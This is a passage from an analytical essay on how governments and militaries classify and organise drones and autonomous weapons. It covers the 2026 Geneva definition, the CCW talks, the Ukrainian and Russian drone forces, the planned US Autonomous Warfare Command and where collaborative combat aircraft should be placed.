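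Not every state has the same duty. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. Turkey, which builds the Kızılelma, isn't a party either. In September 2026 its delegate told the Geneva group that each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

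The Geneva group's final report classifies weapons by autonomy, not by whether anyone is aboard. *EJIL: Talk!'s Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (2026)*, by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the definition the group adopted on 4 September. The definition covers any set of weapons and other components that together can identify, choose and lethally attack a target without an operator stepping in.

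Before the adoption, the group's chair explained that classification depends on a system's capability, not the purpose it was designed for. A CCA with a hunting mode would therefore count as an autonomous weapon even if its pilot approved every missile on a given mission. The label applies to the aircraft, whereas Caton treated autonomy as something that can change during a mission. The chair also explained that a weapon is autonomous if it can choose its own targets within a category, but not if it can only attack a particular formation that the attackers have identified. The Pentagon draws a similar distinction.

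Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text only requires them to be "operating together". Sari warns that in a network, one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and these roles can change during an attack. Equipment that isn't itself a weapon might then need a legal review because it could contribute to one. In the Australian test, the F/A-18F's sensor located the target for the MQ-28. If the MQ-28 had been able to fire without permission, the manned fighter could arguably have been a component of the autonomous weapon, which would make the fighter an extension of the drone.

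| Weapon | INF Treaty, on the American reading | Missile export regime | UN arms register | Geneva definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Not a missile | Strictest category, though the US now reviews it like an aircraft | Unmanned combat aircraft | Outside, because people choose the target |
| Shahed sent to fixed coordinates | Cruise missile | Less strict category, because its warhead is small | Missile | Outside, because people choose the target |
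| CCA with a hunting mode | Not a missile | Depends on how much it could carry | Unmanned combat aircraft | Inside |
| Phalanx on a crewed ship | Not covered | Not covered | No entry of its own | Probably inside |

The Geneva definition is better than the others if the concern is that no person chose the target, but it is much harder to verify. Under the INF Treaty, the airframe of a ground-launched cruise missile counted as a complete missile, so an inspector could count airframes. An inspector can see that a collaborative combat aircraft has no cockpit but can't see whether its software can select targets on its own, and a government could remove that function before the inspection and restore it afterwards.

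The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found the draft of the report good enough to start negotiations but wanted more in it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and asked the group to restore the limit on targets from earlier drafts, which allowed only objects that are military by nature. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. The bus may be a lawful target during that time but, unlike a tank, it could be full of civilians again when the weapon strikes.

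The report then went to a conference of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the group had worked. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules. The conference decides by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties could have blocked a stronger text.

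Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, while campaigners called it two more years of delay. Both descriptions seem fair. After more than a decade of failing to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, governments now have a shared working definition, which would save time if they ever wanted a treaty. But the outcome of 21 November made no weapon illegal, and the countries with the most to give up still have a veto.

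### Ukraine and Russia create drone forces

Unlike diplomats, armed forces have mostly grouped weapons by whether anyone is aboard. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces in February 2024, and they began work that summer as a separate branch alongside the army, navy and air force. Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced a similar force in December 2024, and one of its officers said in November 2025 that it had been set up.

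The speed at which drones were changing explains why both countries created a separate branch better than the drones' effect at the front does. Volunteers and small companies supplied many of Ukraine's early drones, and every brigade had its own favourites, so somebody had to set standards, train operators and spread good ideas. The effect at the front, which both countries had seen, doesn't by itself explain a separate branch, because artillery was the main killer in many earlier wars and most countries left it in the army.

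Ordinary Ukrainian brigades kept their own drone units, and the separate drone branch added specialised regiments and longer-range attacks. Ukraine is therefore an example of both a separate force and integration.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is now planning something similar, an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in a speech on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

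The services, such as the Army and the Air Force, normally recruit people, train them and buy equipment, while combatant commands direct forces in operations. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of both. Special Operations Command already works this way. It has its own budget and can buy some of its equipment.

The Autonomous Warfare Command should reach its initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Planners had until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics, and until 7 January to nominate a commander. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can, according to the memo, delegate powers he already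 has, but the command would then probably have less control over money than Hegseth wants. In *Reshaping Defense*, Cancian (2026) expects a long process for all the initiatives the Pentagon announced that autumn.

Hegseth's best argument is about adaptation. He said that Ukraine's lesson was the need for a system built to adapt, not the merits of any one type of drone. Suppose the enemy introduces a new kind of jamming every eight weeks and it stops all of an army's drones until engineers find an answer. If that takes six weeks, the drones work for only two weeks in every eight. If operators and engineers work together and find the answer in two weeks, the drones work for six. The army gets three times as much use from the same drones. (The figures are invented, but jamming and counter-jamming have followed this pattern in Ukraine.)

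Careers are another reason. An officer who spends ten years with drones may lose promotions to officers who spent them in fighters, especially if former fighter pilots make the decisions. A separate career field gives drone specialists a route to senior rank without flying crewed aircraft, though it doesn't remove that prejudice. Services have also disagreed about who should fly drones. The US Air Force regarded the Predator as an aircraft and had officers trained as pilots fly it, while the Army gave the very similar Gray Eagle to enlisted soldiers.

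The Pentagon has also asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, about three times as much as before, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. A service that has to choose between drones and its next manned fighter may well favour the fighter, as Work and Brimley feared in 2014, but a commander with a separate budget doesn't face that choice.

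But a separate budget doesn't require a separate fighting command. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth had already ordered a single manager for unmanned systems and counter-drone programmes. Hegseth also wants decisions and money to move closer to front-line units, and a new four-star headquarters is a strange way to do that. The headquarters might help if it mainly protects those units from slower parts of the Pentagon, but it could equally slow them down itself.

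The command's name refers to autonomy, but in practice the Pentagon is classifying weapons by whether they carry a crew. The memo says the command's mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and people still remotely control most of the cheap drones that fit this description. The Phalanx is autonomous in its automatic mode, yet nobody seems to be proposing to move it from the Navy's ships to the new command.

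### Drones cut off from the forces they support

The main objection to a separate drone force is that drones rarely fight alone. Suppose an infantry company comes under attack at night, and the nearest 40 drones belong to another force whose commander is saving them to attack an artillery battery behind enemy lines. Either use may be right, but the company's commander can only request them. If the drones belonged to the company's brigade, one officer would be responsible for both defending the company and attacking the battery, and could choose between them.

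An army's jammers can disable its own drones unless the jamming and drone units agree on frequencies and times, and its gunners may shoot down drones they don't recognise. Units solve these practical problems more easily if they train together every week than if they first meet during a battle.

"Unmanned" also doesn't describe a skill well. Someone who maintains an underwater drone needs to know about corrosion, pressure and sonar, most of which a submariner already knows. An FPV drone operator needs to understand trenches. The two wouldn't learn much from each other, although both would benefit from better batteries, radios and software.

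Project Agincourt, the team preparing the American command, is named after the English victory over a larger French army in 1415. Hegseth credited that victory to a new technology, the longbow, but English archers had already used it to beat the French at Crécy almost 70 years earlier. The archers at Agincourt also fought beside armoured men-at-arms, in the same army and under the same king, so the example better supports treating unmanned systems as an extension of manned forces.

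The Pentagon seems aware of the problem. Each service will set up its own component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). A naval component could keep the Navy's drones with people who have experience at sea. How separate the force is will depend partly on whether that component answers mainly to the Navy or to the new command.

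### Where the CCAs belong

The US Air Force is trying to bring its most advanced combat drones closer to manned aircraft. The CCA programme aims to integrate them into fighter squadrons, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*. This fits how the aircraft should fight, because a pilot who plans, flies and reviews missions with the same drones is more likely to know what they will do when the link fails.

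Drones that fight alongside manned fighters don't have to share a base with them in peacetime. In 2025 the Air Force chose Beale Air Force Base in California, known for reconnaissance aircraft rather than fighters, as its preferred home for the first CCA "readiness unit", which would keep the aircraft ready to deploy anywhere. A small staff could look after many stored drones there and send them to fighter units when a war starts, but pilots would get less of the practice they need with them.

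The new command's mission could cover CCAs, since they are unmanned, though its emphasis on large numbers of cheap systems suggests that smaller drones will come first. If it took them over, an F-22 pilot might lead wingmen that belonged to another organisation and had rarely flown with her. Apache crews managed with borrowed drones, but they always had a soldier on the ground ready to take back control, while a CCA pilot might have only the software to rely on.
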